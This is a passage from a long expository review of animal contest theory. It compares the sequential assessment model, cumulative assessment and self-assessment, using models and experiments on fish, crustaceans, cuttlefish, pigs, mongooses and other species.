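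That chance depends on when the rival will leave, which depends on the line that the rest of the population uses. To be an ESS, a line must be the best reply to itself. If every animal left after one or two poor exchanges, many would leave despite being the stronger, and a newcomer that persisted a little longer would win more prizes with little extra fighting. If every animal stayed until it was nearly certain that it was the weaker, a newcomer that left earlier would avoid long fights that it was very likely to lose.

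Under the rule with the fixed total, a higher threshold makes mistakes less likely but prolongs the fight. With T = 3, σ = 1 and a difference of 0.3, the chance that the stronger animal ever reaches its threshold is at most 17%. Doubling T cuts this to less than 3% but makes the fight about twice as long. When the difference is 1, the chance is already below 0.3% with T = 3, so a higher threshold barely helps the animal.

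Leimar and McNamara add a second requirement for a realistic endpoint of evolution. Selection must return the population to the strategy if something displaces it. Simulations by Franz and colleagues give some evidence that thresholds of this kind meet this requirement. They started every population with T = 0, so that animals left at the first sign of weakness, and let T evolve for 5,000 generations in 1,000 groups of ten. When the resource was valuable, T rose well above zero and ended at a similar value in every run. More valuable resources led to higher thresholds and longer fights.

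When the resource was worth little, some populations evolved to take turns instead. In these simulations, every pair in a group met ten times, and an animal's readiness to start a fight could depend on the result of the previous meeting. Turn-taking could evolve for resources worth up to 4, the value lost in four rounds between equals. The animal that had won last time gave way. Fights were rare, and they were very short because turn-takers had no use for a good estimate of who was stronger. Franz and colleagues knew of no study that had looked for this behaviour in animals sharing out a resource, but their result suggests that fighting evolves into careful measurement only if learning who is stronger is worth the fighting it takes.

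Parker and Rubenstein had reached a related conclusion in 1981, two years before the SAM. In their model of contests in which rivals must fight to find out who has the advantage, much depends on how fast the rivals learn relative to how fast they lose fitness, and on whether fights normally become more intense, stay at the same level or calm down. The two-standard-error rule illustrates the first point. If each exchange reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit and σ is 1, the animal loses 16 units in recognising a difference of 0.5. Doubling the fitness loss per exchange raises the total to 32, but doubling the error raises it to 64, because the animal then needs four times as many exchanges.

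### Why displays come before wrestling

Most animals have more than one way to test a rival. A display usually involves little effort or risk but is a poor guide to who would win a fight, while wrestling is tiring or dangerous but much more informative. In the table, each display has a cost of 1 and an error of 2, while each bout of wrestling has a cost of 10 and an error of 0.5. The table again shows the cost of reaching two standard errors, and an animal can't wrestle for less than one whole bout.

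| Difference in strength | Cost using displays only | Cost using wrestling only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 40 |

Displays take less effort than wrestling to recognise a large difference, but more to recognise a small one. The rivals don't know in advance how large the difference is, so it makes sense to begin with displays. If four displays, which take only 4 units of effort in total, have not settled the contest, the difference is probably below 2, and wrestling becomes the better choice.

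Enquist, Leimar and colleagues extended the SAM to several behaviours in 1990, and found that the stable strategy divides a fight into phases of this kind. The extended model also predicts that each behaviour occurs at a constant rate within a phase. It predicts that a phase the rivals complete lasts equally long whether or not they are closely matched, because the move to the next phase depends on how much sampling they have done. A large mismatch makes it more likely that one rival leaves before the phase ends.

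This second prediction could help distinguish the SAM from the CAM, which also predicts longer fights between close rivals. If animals escalated after suffering a certain amount of damage, they would tend to escalate sooner against a much stronger rival.

### Owners, intruders and unequal needs

The basic model assumes that neither animal has reason to think itself the stronger before the fight, but ownership can provide one. If stronger animals more often win and keep territories, an intruder should expect the average owner to be stronger than itself, so its initial estimate of its relative strength should be below zero. Leimar and Enquist applied the SAM to contests between owners and intruders in 1984.

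The effect of such an expectation should fade as a fight goes on. Suppose owners are stronger than intruders by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and each exchange measures the difference with an error of 1. An intruder that observes no difference in the first exchange should still estimate that it is weaker by 0.25. That estimate should fall to 0.1 after four exchanges that average zero, and to 0.03 after 16. If this expectation were the only reason that owners win, their advantage should be largest in contests that end quickly.

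Parker and Rubenstein described a case in which ownership can settle a contest outright. When two rivals are similar in strength and need, and the owner tends to be better placed, an "owner wins" rule can persist because the intruders that would gain by breaking it can't tell that they would. The rule works only as long as owners usually have the advantage, so it isn't an arbitrary convention.

In 1987, Enquist and Leimar extended the model to rivals that value the prize differently. An animal with more to gain should accept worse odds, so its line lies further below zero and it stays after observations that would make another animal leave. It therefore wins some contests it would have lost on strength alone. When the prize is worth little to both rivals, fights are short and do little harm to either animal, but the outcome is a less reliable guide to which is stronger.

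In *Tilapia zillii*, an African cichlid, the value a male places on a territory seems to affect who wins a fight more than body size does. Males defend territories in which they dig nests, and their testes vary greatly in size. Neat (1996), in *Behavioural and physiological studies of fighting in male Tilapia Zillii (Cichlidae)*, staged fights between males that differed in body weight and testis weight. Relative testis weight predicted the winner much better than relative body weight. Neat took this to mean that males that are ready to breed value a territory more and fight harder for it. Smaller males also bit more, especially if they went on to win. Even so, their behaviour during mouth wrestling, in which two fish grip each other by the jaws and push, suggested that they were assessing relative body size.

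### Tests on cichlid fish

The fish most closely associated with the SAM is *Nannacara anomala*, a dwarf cichlid from South America. Two males begin by spreading their fins and showing each other their sides. If neither submits, they beat their tails to push water at each other, and the longest fights go on to mouth wrestling.

Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, paired males that differed markedly in weight. Weight predicted the winner very well. The smaller the difference, the longer the fight and the more likely it was to escalate from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Both results fit the SAM, although the first would also fit the CAM.

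The 1990 version of the model covered the whole sequence of behaviours, and Enquist, Leimar and colleagues compared it with fights between *Nannacara* males. Leimar and McNamara describe this as a tentative application that showed qualitative agreement. Less demanding displays came early, and more demanding and informative behaviours came later, in the longer contests between well-matched fish. The roaring, parallel walking and antler fighting of red deer broadly follow the same order. Other species fit less well. Neat notes that phases are distinct in *Nannacara* but less clear in *Oreochromis mossambicus*, another cichlid. Leimar and McNamara accept that no model has conclusively explained when and why contests fall into phases.

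Koops and Grant tested the model on a wider range of opponents in *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* (1993). The larger fish in each pair weighed between 1.02 and 4.86 times as much as the smaller. The fights followed a consistent order of lateral display, biting, mouth wrestling and circling, and they were shorter when the weight ratio was larger. The length of completed phases did not depend on the weight ratio, as the SAM predicts. This is the most distinctive of the three results, but an experiment can also fail to find a relationship because it has too few fights or too much variation.

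In the model, one behaviour gives way to the next, but the behaviours of the convict cichlids overlapped in time. The length of their contests also varied in ways that the model did not explain. Koops and Grant still judged the structure of the fights to be consistent with the logic of the SAM. That seems fair for the order of events, but a model of measurement ought eventually to account for the variation in length too, since in the model much of that variation comes from the animals' errors.

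Daigle returned to *Nannacara* to find out what the fish were measuring. Before staging 69 fights, Daigle weighed the males, timed how quickly they displayed at a smaller rival, and made them swim against a current to measure their stamina and top speed. None of the four traits was significantly correlated with any other. Eleven fights ended during lateral display, 29 during tail beating and 29 during mouth wrestling. The shortest lasted 3 seconds and the longest 36 minutes.

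The SAM's central prediction did not clearly hold. Fights tended to be shorter when the males differed more in weight, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and just missed statistical significance. Differences in the other three traits had almost no relationship with total length. The winners, on the other hand, differed by phase:

| Phase in which the fight ended | Heavier fish won | Faster fish won |
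|---|---|---|
| Lateral display | 7 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Tail beating | 19 of 24 | 9 of 22 |
| Mouth wrestling | 8 of 18 | 18 of 24 |

Daigle concluded that males assess weight by tail beating and swimming ability by mouth wrestling. If so, they test one component of fighting ability and then, if that doesn't settle the fight, another, whereas the basic model assumes that they refine a single estimate throughout. This would help explain the weak correlation with weight, because a difference in weight matters little once the fish are testing swimming ability.

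The result for mouth wrestling is weaker than the result for weight in tail beating, and it needs to be replicated. If speed made no difference, the faster fish would still win at least 18 of 24 fights in about one of every 90 experiments. Daigle compared four traits in three phases, and the chance that at least one of 12 such comparisons would give a result this strong by luck is roughly one in eight. Some males also fought as many as six times, so the fights were not fully independent.

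Another way to test the model is to make each exchange riskier. The switching line should then move closer to zero, so animals should give up on weaker evidence. Predators add risk because a fighting animal is less watchful. *Fight, fatigue and flight* reports that in several experiments, fighting animals were slower than solitary ones to detect an approaching predator and flee. Brick and Jakobsson found in 2002 that fighting animals alerted to a predator became less aggressive and more vigilant.

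The effect is in the right direction, but an animal that fights to its own limit should also give up sooner when fighting becomes more dangerous. The SAM also predicts, more specifically, that the weaker rival should win more often under these conditions, because both animals have less information when they decide.

### Learning about oneself or about the rival

In the SAM, each exchange measures the difference between two animals. Leimar and McNamara report a criticism of this assumption: in many contests, an animal may learn more specifically about its own strength and condition, or about its rival's. For example, an animal watching a rival's side display could learn the rival's length but nothing new about itself. An animal that becomes exhausted while wrestling could learn more about its own stamina than about its opponent's.

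The distinction affects who wins. If the average strength in a population is 10, an animal of strength 9 that learns only about itself will come to think it is weaker than its rival by 1, whoever the rival is. It might then give up against a rival of strength 8, which it would probably have beaten, and take just as long to give up against a rival of strength 12. If it already knows its own strength and learns only about the rival, it can tell these two rivals apart, and it behaves much as the SAM predicts. An animal that learns only about itself is in effect using self-assessment, even if it samples and averages exactly as the model describes.

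Neat's measurements show that fighting changes an animal's state in ways it could respond to. In *Tilapia* fights, both males used up sugar reserves in their muscles and liver. Losers had more lactate in their muscles than winners, a sign of harder anaerobic effort, and had lost more scales. Neat concluded that this accumulated exertion and injury probably underlies decisions to continue, escalate or give up. That is closer to the CAM than to the SAM, although the same fish also seemed to be assessing relative size.

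In *Game theory models of animal contests* (2019), a reply to experimental critics of mutual assessment, Leimar argued that contestants often resolve conflicts at lower cost by gaining information, and that this is a major reason fights are limited. That information could be about the rival, the animal itself or both, and Leimar and McNamara acknowledge that game theory has not yet explored how the stable strategy would differ between these cases.

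## How experiments tell comparison from endurance, and what they find

Until 2003, biologists usually tested for mutual assessment by checking whether contests were shorter when the rivals were less equal, as the SAM predicts. Researchers found this pattern in many kinds of animal, and mutual assessment gained wide support. Taylor and Elwood then showed that the pattern also appears when the animals don't compare themselves with their rivals, because very unequal pairs tend to have weak losers.

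Suppose five animals can fight for at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and each fights every other once. As in the damselfly model, a contest ends when the weaker animal reaches its limit. If the two limits differ by 40 minutes, the loser must be the weakest of the five, and the contest lasts 10 minutes. If they differ by 10, the loser can be any animal except the strongest, and the four possible contests last 25 minutes on average.

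| Difference between the two limits (minutes) | Number of contests | Average length (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 15 |
| 40 | 1 | 10 |

A researcher who plotted contest length against the difference between the rivals would find a clear downward slope and might well conclude that the animals had assessed each other. Taylor and Elwood warned that many published reports of mutual assessment could have arisen in this way.

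Spider contests revealed the problem. According to Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, male orb-weaving spiders fighting over females stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs, apparently to compare them. Yet the winner's size did not affect how long these contests lasted, so the losers did not seem to be using the information available from the display. Phil Taylor, who had just found self-assessment in a jumping spider, also to his surprise, contacted Robert Elwood about it. They then investigated together why the usual analysis had pointed to comparison.

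### Looking at winners and losers separately

Taylor and Elwood addressed this problem by examining how a contest's length depends on the loser's strength and, separately, on the winner's. Suppose the same five animals do compare themselves, and the weaker one leaves after 50 minutes minus the difference in their strengths. The next table groups the ten contests by the winner's strength.

| Winner's strength | Average length if losers fight to their own limits | Average length if losers compare |
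|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |

If losers compare themselves with their opponents, a stronger winner shortens the contest, because the loser recognises sooner that it is weaker. If losers instead fight to their own limits, contests with stronger winners are longer, but only because stronger winners can beat opponents with higher limits. The animal with a limit of 20 can beat only the weakest animal, while the one with a limit of 50 can beat all the others, including some that last a long time. This link disappears when the analysis holds the loser's strength constant, so researchers often put both strengths into the same regression.

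All the models predict that stronger losers hold out longer, so experimenters need to look beyond the loser's strength to tell them apart. Measuring the winner's strength distinguishes some of them. The table gives the expected direction of each link between strength and contest length, and a further test on evenly matched rivals. "Positive" means that contests last longer as strength rises.

| Model | Loser's RHP | Winner's RHP | Average RHP of evenly matched rivals |
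|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment without harm from the rival | Positive | Weakly positive or none | Positive |
| CAM | Positive | Negative | Positive, but disputed |
| SAM | Positive | Negative | None |

By early 2009, researchers had found both a positive link with the loser and a negative link with the winner in shore crabs, house crickets, a jumping spider and a killifish. Briffa and Elwood still doubted that any of these animals settles contests purely by mutual assessment, because the CAM predicts the same two links from damage alone.

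### Separating information from damage

One way to tell the CAM from the SAM is to compare contests between two strong, evenly matched animals with contests between two weak ones. Under the SAM, both contests should last equally long, because the difference in strength between rivals is equally small. Under the CAM, the strong pair's contest should last longer, because each animal can bear more damage.

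The prediction for the CAM holds only if the ability to bear damage grows faster with strength than the ability to inflict it. In the invented figures for dung flies, the two effects cancelled out, and two large males fought for exactly as long as two small ones. Tim Fawcett and Sophie Mowles argued in 2013 that both models predict no link in evenly matched pairs. If they are right, finding no link counts against pure self-assessment but does not distinguish the CAM from the SAM.

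Briffa and Elwood recommended looking at how the fight unfolds as well as how long it lasts. In the CAM, animals can speed up or slow down within a phase, while in the SAM they become more aggressive only when they move to the next phase. Fallow deer clash head-on less and less often as a fight goes on, which fits self-assessment but not the SAM. House crickets both escalate and de-escalate, and losers seem to use more energy than winners, so Briffa and Elwood thought the crickets follow a cumulative rule.

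Hermit crab fights are harder to classify. The attacker raps its shell against the defender's in bouts that can become more or less vigorous. Briffa and Elwood thought a version of the CAM described these fights reasonably well. But measurements of the crabs' energy reserves suggested that attackers and defenders may decide in different ways, and no model at the time allowed for that.

Checking whether rivals match each other's behaviour is a less reliable test. The text of Briffa and Elwood's article lists matching as a prediction of the SAM, but the summary table lists it only for the energetic war of attrition. A researcher could therefore use the same observation for or against the SAM, depending on which part they followed.

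A more direct method is to interrupt the fight. If an animal keeps track of its rival's strength, that should affect how motivated it is to resume. *Startle durations reveal visual assessment abilities during contests between convict cichlids* (2010) describes an experiment on pairs of male fish of unequal size. A sudden stimulus startled one fish into stopping, and the time it took to resume fighting was used to measure its motivation. This test doesn't depend on how long the whole contest lasts, so it avoids the error that Taylor and Elwood identified.

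### Mantis shrimp and cuttlefish

The mantis shrimp *Neogonodactylus bredini* fights over burrows in coral rubble with the limbs it uses to smash snail shells. The blows could easily do damage, but the animal about to be hit usually coils its armoured tailplate in front of its body. In an earlier set of 34 contests, 94% of the 227 strikes landed on the tailplate. Exchanging strikes could therefore be a way to wear a rival down or a fairly safe way to assess it.

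Patrick Green and Sheila Patek tested these possibilities in a 2018 study. They let one animal settle into an artificial burrow for several hours and then introduced an intruder. They paired the animals at random in 35 contests and matched them to within 5% in length in 29. They measured RHP by body mass.

In the random pairs, contests were shorter when the winner was heavier, which counts against pure self-assessment but not against the CAM. In the evenly matched pairs, contest length was unrelated to the rivals' average mass. Green and Patek acknowledged that, because this test is disputed, the two results could not fully rule out the CAM.

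They then recorded the order of 14 behaviours and looked for transitions that happened more often than in 10,000 random reshufflings of the data. Contests typically moved from watching and approaching to displays and flicks of the antennae, and then to exchanging strikes. The animals rarely returned to an earlier phase. Sparring made up 64% of the recorded behaviours in pairs of similar length, compared with 38% in random pairs. Green and Patek concluded that the SAM fitted best.

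That conclusion depends largely on the order of behaviours. The negative link with the winner's mass came mainly from winners that already held the burrow, and holding it was a large advantage. In random pairs, an intruder had to be heavier by about half the average animal's mass to have an even chance of winning. Finding no link in matched pairs is also weak evidence that none exists, since there were only 29 contests. Green and Patek left open the possibility that the animals follow a cumulative rule once they start exchanging strikes.

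In *Giant Australian cuttlefish use mutual assessment to resolve male-male contests*, Schnell, Smith and colleagues (2015) put two males in a tank with a clear partition that kept them from touching. Each of the 22 males was meant to face one opponent within 7% of his own body length and another whose length differed by at least 20%. The researchers recorded 75 contests in 21 trials. Larger males were more likely to win, and how long the loser persisted depended on the difference in size rather than on either male's size alone.

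This is stronger evidence than a similar result from a physical fight, because the partition prevented a larger rival from shortening the contest by injuring his opponent. The loser must have responded to something he perceived. Schnell and colleagues also found no relationship between escalation rates and the outcome or length of contests, which they took as evidence against the CAM. They ruled out the energetic war of attrition because winners and losers did not match each other's behaviour. That step relies on the predictions in Briffa and Elwood's table. Under the predictions in their text, the same finding would have counted against the SAM.

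In a second experiment, Schnell and colleagues interrupted contests by showing one of the males a female. They used 12 other males, in pairs of unequal size, and revealed the female a minute after both had begun to display. The male that saw her stopped to inspect her, then returned to the contest. Larger males returned sooner, and males facing larger opponents took longer. Under pure self-assessment, a large male might also return sooner, but his opponent's size should make no difference.

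These experiments cover only contests by display. In the wild, large males sometimes escalate to pushing and grappling, and they could use another rule at that stage. The 75 contests were also not fully independent, since the same two males could have as many as seven in one trial.

### Changing the rule with the phase or with experience

Some animals seem to switch from mutual assessment to self-assessment during a contest. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Switching assessment strategy during a contest*, studied the killifish *Kryptolebias marmoratus*, whose contests begin with mutual displays and can escalate to attacks. The fish used mutual assessment to decide whether to escalate, but once they were attacking each other, they used self-assessment to decide how long to continue. Hsu and colleagues recommended analysing the phases separately because the total length of a contest depends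 on both decisions. An animal could compare itself with its rival before fighting and still appear to use self-assessment if the fight took up most of the contest.

Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, asked whether animals have to learn to compare themselves with a rival. They used 316 young domestic pigs that had lived only with their littermates. At 10 weeks, each pig met a stranger in an arena with nothing to compete for, and the contest ended when one retreated without fighting back for a minute. At 12 weeks, 55% of the pigs joined new groups, each containing four strangers, and gained intense fighting experience. Afterwards they had an average of 124 scratches, while the control pigs, which had stayed with their siblings, had 7. At 13 weeks, each pig faced another stranger with the same level of experience.

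The pigs with the most experience did not use mutual assessment, although the researchers had expected them to. In their second contest, these pigs inflicted and received more scratches when the loser was heavier, while the winner's weight made no difference. That fits self-assessment, as did the results for all the pigs in their first contest. Only the control pigs, which had been in one earlier contest, showed the pattern expected of mutual assessment. In their contests, the time before any fight was longer when the loser was heavier and shorter when the winner was heavier. If a fight followed, neither weight had a detectable effect on it.

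Camerlink and colleagues suggest that, for the experienced pigs, a run of aggressive strangers may have made gathering information not worthwhile. The result needs repeating before it can support much explanation. They estimated 30 effects (two animals' weights on five measures in three groups), of which one or two would be statistically significant by chance alone. Six were, and the case for mutual assessment rests on two of those. Weight was also only a rough guide to RHP in these pigs, since winners averaged 46 kg and losers 44 kg.

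Another of their results is easy to misread in a similar way. In the second round, 45 of 61 pairs of unequal weight settled the contest without a fight, compared with 38 of 76 pairs of similar weight. This could mean that the lighter pig in an unequal pair recognised its disadvantage. But unequal pairs also tend to contain lighter losers, which might have given up early against any opponent.

A later experiment on pigs also found self-assessment where the researchers had expected comparison. In *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) counted how often piglets play-fought before weaning, then staged contests between strangers at eight weeks. They combined contest length, scratches and changes in the blood into a single measure of cost. Costs followed the pattern of self-assessment in the 19 pairs that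 had played a lot, but fitted neither self-assessment nor mutual assessment in the 19 pairs that had played little. Weller and colleagues suggest that play may teach a pig how strong it is, which would help it set a sensible limit for itself. With so few pairs, this is speculative, but it would also explain why the experienced fighters in the larger experiment ignored their opponents' weight.

### Contests with more than two animals

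Banded mongooses live in groups and fight neighbouring groups over food and females. These contests account for at least 10% of adult deaths with a known cause, so a group could gain much by recognising a stronger opponent and leaving. Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, used 21 years of records from Uganda to find out whether groups do this. They knew of only one earlier attempt to apply this test to contests between groups, a study of human wars.

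The records covered 633 contests, of which 253 had enough detail for the main analysis. They didn't include how long the contests lasted, so Rayner and colleagues looked at whether each one turned into a physical fight. They measured a group's strength by its number of adult males and the age of its oldest male, both of which help to predict which group wins.

Fights were more likely when the losing group had more males, with the odds rising by about 70% for each increase of one standard deviation. The number of males in the winning group had no clear effect. Its estimated effect was slightly positive, whereas mutual assessment predicts a negative one. The age of the oldest male in either group had no detectable effect.

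Rayner and colleagues suggest that a group has plenty of time to learn its own strength, through play and internal contests, but only moments to judge its opponents. They also tested whether one bold individual might commit the whole group to a fight, and still found support for self-assessment. Observers often couldn't tell which group had escalated, a limitation that is hard to avoid in the field. The test of mutual assessment concerns the loser's decision to leave, but a fight may reflect the eventual winner's decision as much as the loser's.

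Male green swordtails, which are small freshwater fish, often have to defend a female against several rivals. For *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment* (2025), Green, Kelley and Caves placed each of 26 males in a tank with a live female in a clear cylinder and a screen at each end. The screens showed two animated males that differed only in size. Over 330 trials, they recorded how long each live male spent near the larger rival, and compared seven statistical explanations of that time.

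The best of the seven explanations used only the average size of the two rivals. It had a weight of 0.57, where the weights of all seven add up to 1. Self-assessment and mutual assessment had about 0.04 each, less than an explanation that ignored size. When the rivals were larger on average, males spent less time near the larger one and tended to stay closer to the female. Green and colleagues take this to mean that males respond to the general level of competition.

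The animated fish, however, never attacked or retreated, and the experiment measured where the live male swam, not when he gave up. An earlier study of real contests between pairs of swordtails had supported mutual assessment. The new result is therefore better evidence about how a male divides his attention among several rivals than about how he decides to leave a fight with one.

Green and colleagues also tested whether the males judged size differences in proportion to body size, as many animals do, and found little sign of this in their behaviour. A difference of 2 mm is 40% of the larger animal's size when rivals measure 3 and 5 mm, but only 6% when they measure 30 and 32 mm. Proportional judgement still matters for the test on evenly matched rivals. If animals perceive size this way, two large rivals that differ by 2 mm will take longer to recognise the difference than two small ones.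 Their longer contest could look like self-assessment unless the researcher also measures the difference in proportion.

### The pattern across species

Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, pooled the results of studies on many species in a meta-analysis. When rivals were paired at random, contests lasted longer if the loser was stronger, but their length had no consistent link to the winner's strength. When rivals were evenly matched, contests lasted longer if both were stronger. Pure self-assessment predicts these results, and Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species follow the rules of a war of attrition.

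Results were not much more alike among closely related species than among distant ones, and they were similar for species that fight with and without physical contact. The similarity between contact and non-contact species is some evidence against the CAM, because if damage from the rival were an important reason for giving up, a stronger winner should shorten contests mainly in species that make contact.

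The meta-analysis also found that more unequal rivals were less likely to escalate, although this result varied more than the others. Rivals may be comparing themselves before the fight begins, as in killifish, or the result could again arise because the losers in unequal pairs tend to be weak.

Pinto and colleagues found that most species that seem to follow a war of attrition don't behave as those models assume. Rayner and colleagues cite a count of 36 species with support for self-assessment, 34 of which violated the models' assumptions, such as that animals fight without physical contact or in a single phase. The evidence that the winner's strength has little effect on how long a typical contest lasts is therefore stronger than the evidence that any existing model explains why.

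### How much thinking a comparison needs

One reason to doubt mutual assessment is that it seems to demand a lot of an animal, which would have to judge its own strength and its rival's, then compare the two. Elwood and Gareth Arnott discussed this in 2012 in *Understanding how animals fight with Lloyd Morgan's canon*. The canon is a rule from early animal psychology that researchers should not explain behaviour by a complex mental process if a simpler one will do. According to Schnell and colleagues, Elwood and Arnott argued that many studies provide too little evidence that animals compare traits such as body size or claw size.

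Fawcett and Mowles replied in 2013 with *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*. By Schnell and colleagues' account, the two sides agreed on more than a reader would guess from the papers' titles. Both pointed out that the original SAM doesn't require an explicit comparison, because the animal already perceives a relative measure. A stag that is losing ground in a pushing match can leave without separately estimating the other stag's strength.

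On this view, the SAM and the CAM make rather similar demands on an animal, because in Franz and colleagues' version of the SAM, as in the CAM, it only has to keep a running total. In the SAM a good exchange can cancel out a bad one, but in the CAM harming the rival does not reduce the harm already suffered. An experimenter could test this difference directly if they could arrange for an animal to do well in a few exchanges without sparing it any effort or injury. The animal should then persist longer only under the SAM.

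The cuttlefish are a better case for comparison in the stricter sense. A male looking at a rival through a partition sees the rival's size, not the difference between their sizes, so he has to relate it to his own somehow. But he might need to remember only one size, if he had learned from earlier contests how large a rival has to be to beat him.

The dispute is partly about two separate questions, because the experiments test whether a rival's strength affects an animal's decision to leave, and a positive result does not show whether the animal holds two estimates in its head. An animal's limited mental abilities are also not a good reason to rule out mutual assessment in advance. Camerlink and colleagues suggest that the idea may appeal to researchers because humans are good at such comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the evidence but not an argument against the model.

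### One species, several rules

Most of this research tries to assign each species to one model. Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) argue in *Further mismeasures of animal contests* that this is a mistake, because each individual has its own way of assessing a contest, which can change between contests and within one. They also describe a spectrum that runs from self-assessment, where an animal uses information only about itself, to using information only about its opponent, with mutual assessment in the middle. The swordtails, which responded to their rivals' size but apparently not to their own, would be near the opponent-only end.

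The killifish and the pigs both fit this proposal, which changes how averages should be interpreted. If each loser among the five animals from the start of this section is equally likely to fight to its own limit or to compare itself with its rival, contests last 25 minutes on average, whatever the winner's strength. They last longer when the loser is stronger, from 17.5 minutes for the weakest loser to 40 for the strongest. Evenly matched contests also last longer when both animals are stronger, because half the losers fight to their own limits. Pinto and colleagues found these same three results across species and interpreted them as self-assessment, yet half the losers in this example compare themselves with their rivals.

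The average is flat partly because of the numbers chosen. An analysis that held the loser's strength constant would still show an effect of the winner's strength, but it would be half as large as if every loser compared itself with its rival, and a study of 20 or 30 contests could easily miss it. Researchers would need to observe the same individuals in several contests to find out whether a weak effect means that every animal takes a little account of its rival or that some take a lot and others none.

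In a comment on the proposal, Parker traces the assumption that rivals know about each other to the earliest models. The assumption suits stags better than damselflies, whose fat is hidden from their rivals. If individuals can vary their rule, an animal might compare itself with its rival when the rival's strength is easy to see, and otherwise fight until it reaches its own limit.

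## When comparing strengths pays, and when the weaker rival fights on

Information about a rival is useful to an animal only if it could change what the animal does, and collecting it takes time or energy, or involves risk. In 2014 Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap built a model to find out when collecting it is worthwhile. They adapted the Hawk–Dove game by dividing the animals into weak and strong. A strong animal always beats a weak one, two animals of the same class are equally likely to win, and each side loses an amount C by fighting, whoever wins.

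Each animal knows its own class and how common each class is, but not its rival's class. If it makes no effort to find out, it guesses each class as often as that class occurs in the population, so if half the animals are weak, it guesses that half its rivals are weak. Each unit of effort removes the same fraction of its remaining errors. An animal that thinks it is stronger escalates, and one that thinks it is weaker withdraws. Selection sets how much effort animals put into assessment and how often they escalate against a rival that seems to be their equal. A population that makes no effort is using self-assessment.

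Mutual assessment evolves when animals lose little by reducing errors compared with what they lose by fighting. How small that loss must be depends on the value of the prize. If C = 10, weak and strong animals are equally common, and the prize is worth only 4, weak animals withdraw from everyone, so they have no use for information. Strong animals do, because a weak rival will give up the prize, while a fight between two strong animals leaves each with 2 − 10 = −8 on average. If the prize is worth 40 instead, strong animals fight everyone, since they gain 20 − 10 = 10 on average even against a strong rival. Weak animals then need the information, because they gain 10 on average by fighting each other and lose 10 by fighting a strong rival.

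Between these cases, when the prize is worth 10 to 20, strong animals always fight and weak ones always withdraw. No animal's decision depends on its rival, so self-assessment is stable however easy it is to assess the rival. The model therefore predicts that a more valuable prize should move animals from mutual assessment towards self-assessment where they lose a lot by fighting, relative to the prize, and from self-assessment towards mutual assessment where they lose little.

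The result for the middle range depends on Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap's simplifying assumption that a newcomer differs from the population in only one respect, either its effort at assessment or its readiness to fight. With a prize of 15, a weak newcomer that differed in both could recognise other weak animals, escalate against them and take the whole 15 unopposed instead of getting 7.5. It would still withdraw from strong rivals. If assessment took little enough effort, this newcomer's strategy would spread.

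Some ways of assessing a rival, such as a pushing match, also give the rival information. This helps strong animals and hurts weak ones, because a weak animal does better when its rival misjudges it. Where the prize is large, the weak animals that most need to compare themselves with others also have the most to hide, and in most such populations two-way information makes mutual assessment less likely to evolve. Where fights are very damaging, two-way information makes it more likely, since the rivals in effect share the work of assessment. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap contrast this with the sequential assessment model (SAM), in which both rivals cooperate fully in exchanging information. They note that in *Nannacara* fights the smaller fish performed fewer of the displays that gave accurate information.

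Other observations fit the model. Killifish and several other species seem to stop comparing strengths once they begin to fight, when assessment becomes more demanding. Jumping spiders that had met before showed more signs of mutual assessment than strangers did, as expected if experience makes assessment more accurate for the same effort. But these observations came before the model, and few researchers have tried to measure how demanding assessment is for an animal.

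### Rivals that meet again

An animal that keeps meeting the same rival can assess it once and use the result for a long time. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, simulated pairs of animals that met 1,000 times over a prize worth 1. The winner of a fight lost 0.1, and the loser lost 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the tournament. The animals didn't know their chances of winning and could learn them only by fighting. Hall and colleagues tested 16 rules for learning from fights, matching them against each other and against nine fixed rules.

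The best learners escalated at first and gave way if they lost often enough. After that, the weaker animal let the stronger one take the prize each time. The early fighting lasted longer when the rivals were closely matched, much as a single fight does in the SAM. In separate simulations where animals knew their chances from the start, dominance was again the usual outcome. Sharing was stable only between rivals of similar strength, and only if fighting did little harm.

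One fixed rule, "Grim", resisted all the learners. An animal following it shares until its rival escalates, then escalates in every later round. Grims always share with each other, but a learner that starts a fight to find out its chances of winning never gets another peaceful round. Assessment by fighting therefore does well only where a first attack doesn't bring permanent retaliation.

### When losing leaves no future

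An animal that dies in a fight loses only the offspring it would otherwise have had later. Call these F, and suppose a fight continues until one rival is dead. An animal that withdraws keeps F. One that stays has a chance p of getting both the prize and its future, so staying is worth p(V + F). It should stay if

p > F/(V + F).

For a prize worth 10 offspring, an animal that expects 30 more offspring later should fight to the death only if its chance of winning is above 75%. If it expects 10 more, the threshold is 50%, and if it expects one, 9%. Two equal rivals should both fight to the death once the prize is worth more than the offspring each expects later. An animal that expects no later offspring should fight however small its chance of winning, so it gains nothing by finding out how strong its rival is.

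Enquist and Leimar developed this idea in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), using a version of the SAM in which a fight ends when one animal gives up or dies. They found that the balance between the value of the prize and the value of the future was an important influence on the outcome. In the model, an animal whose future is worth less has a switching line further below zero, and an animal with no future has no switching line, so it never gives up.

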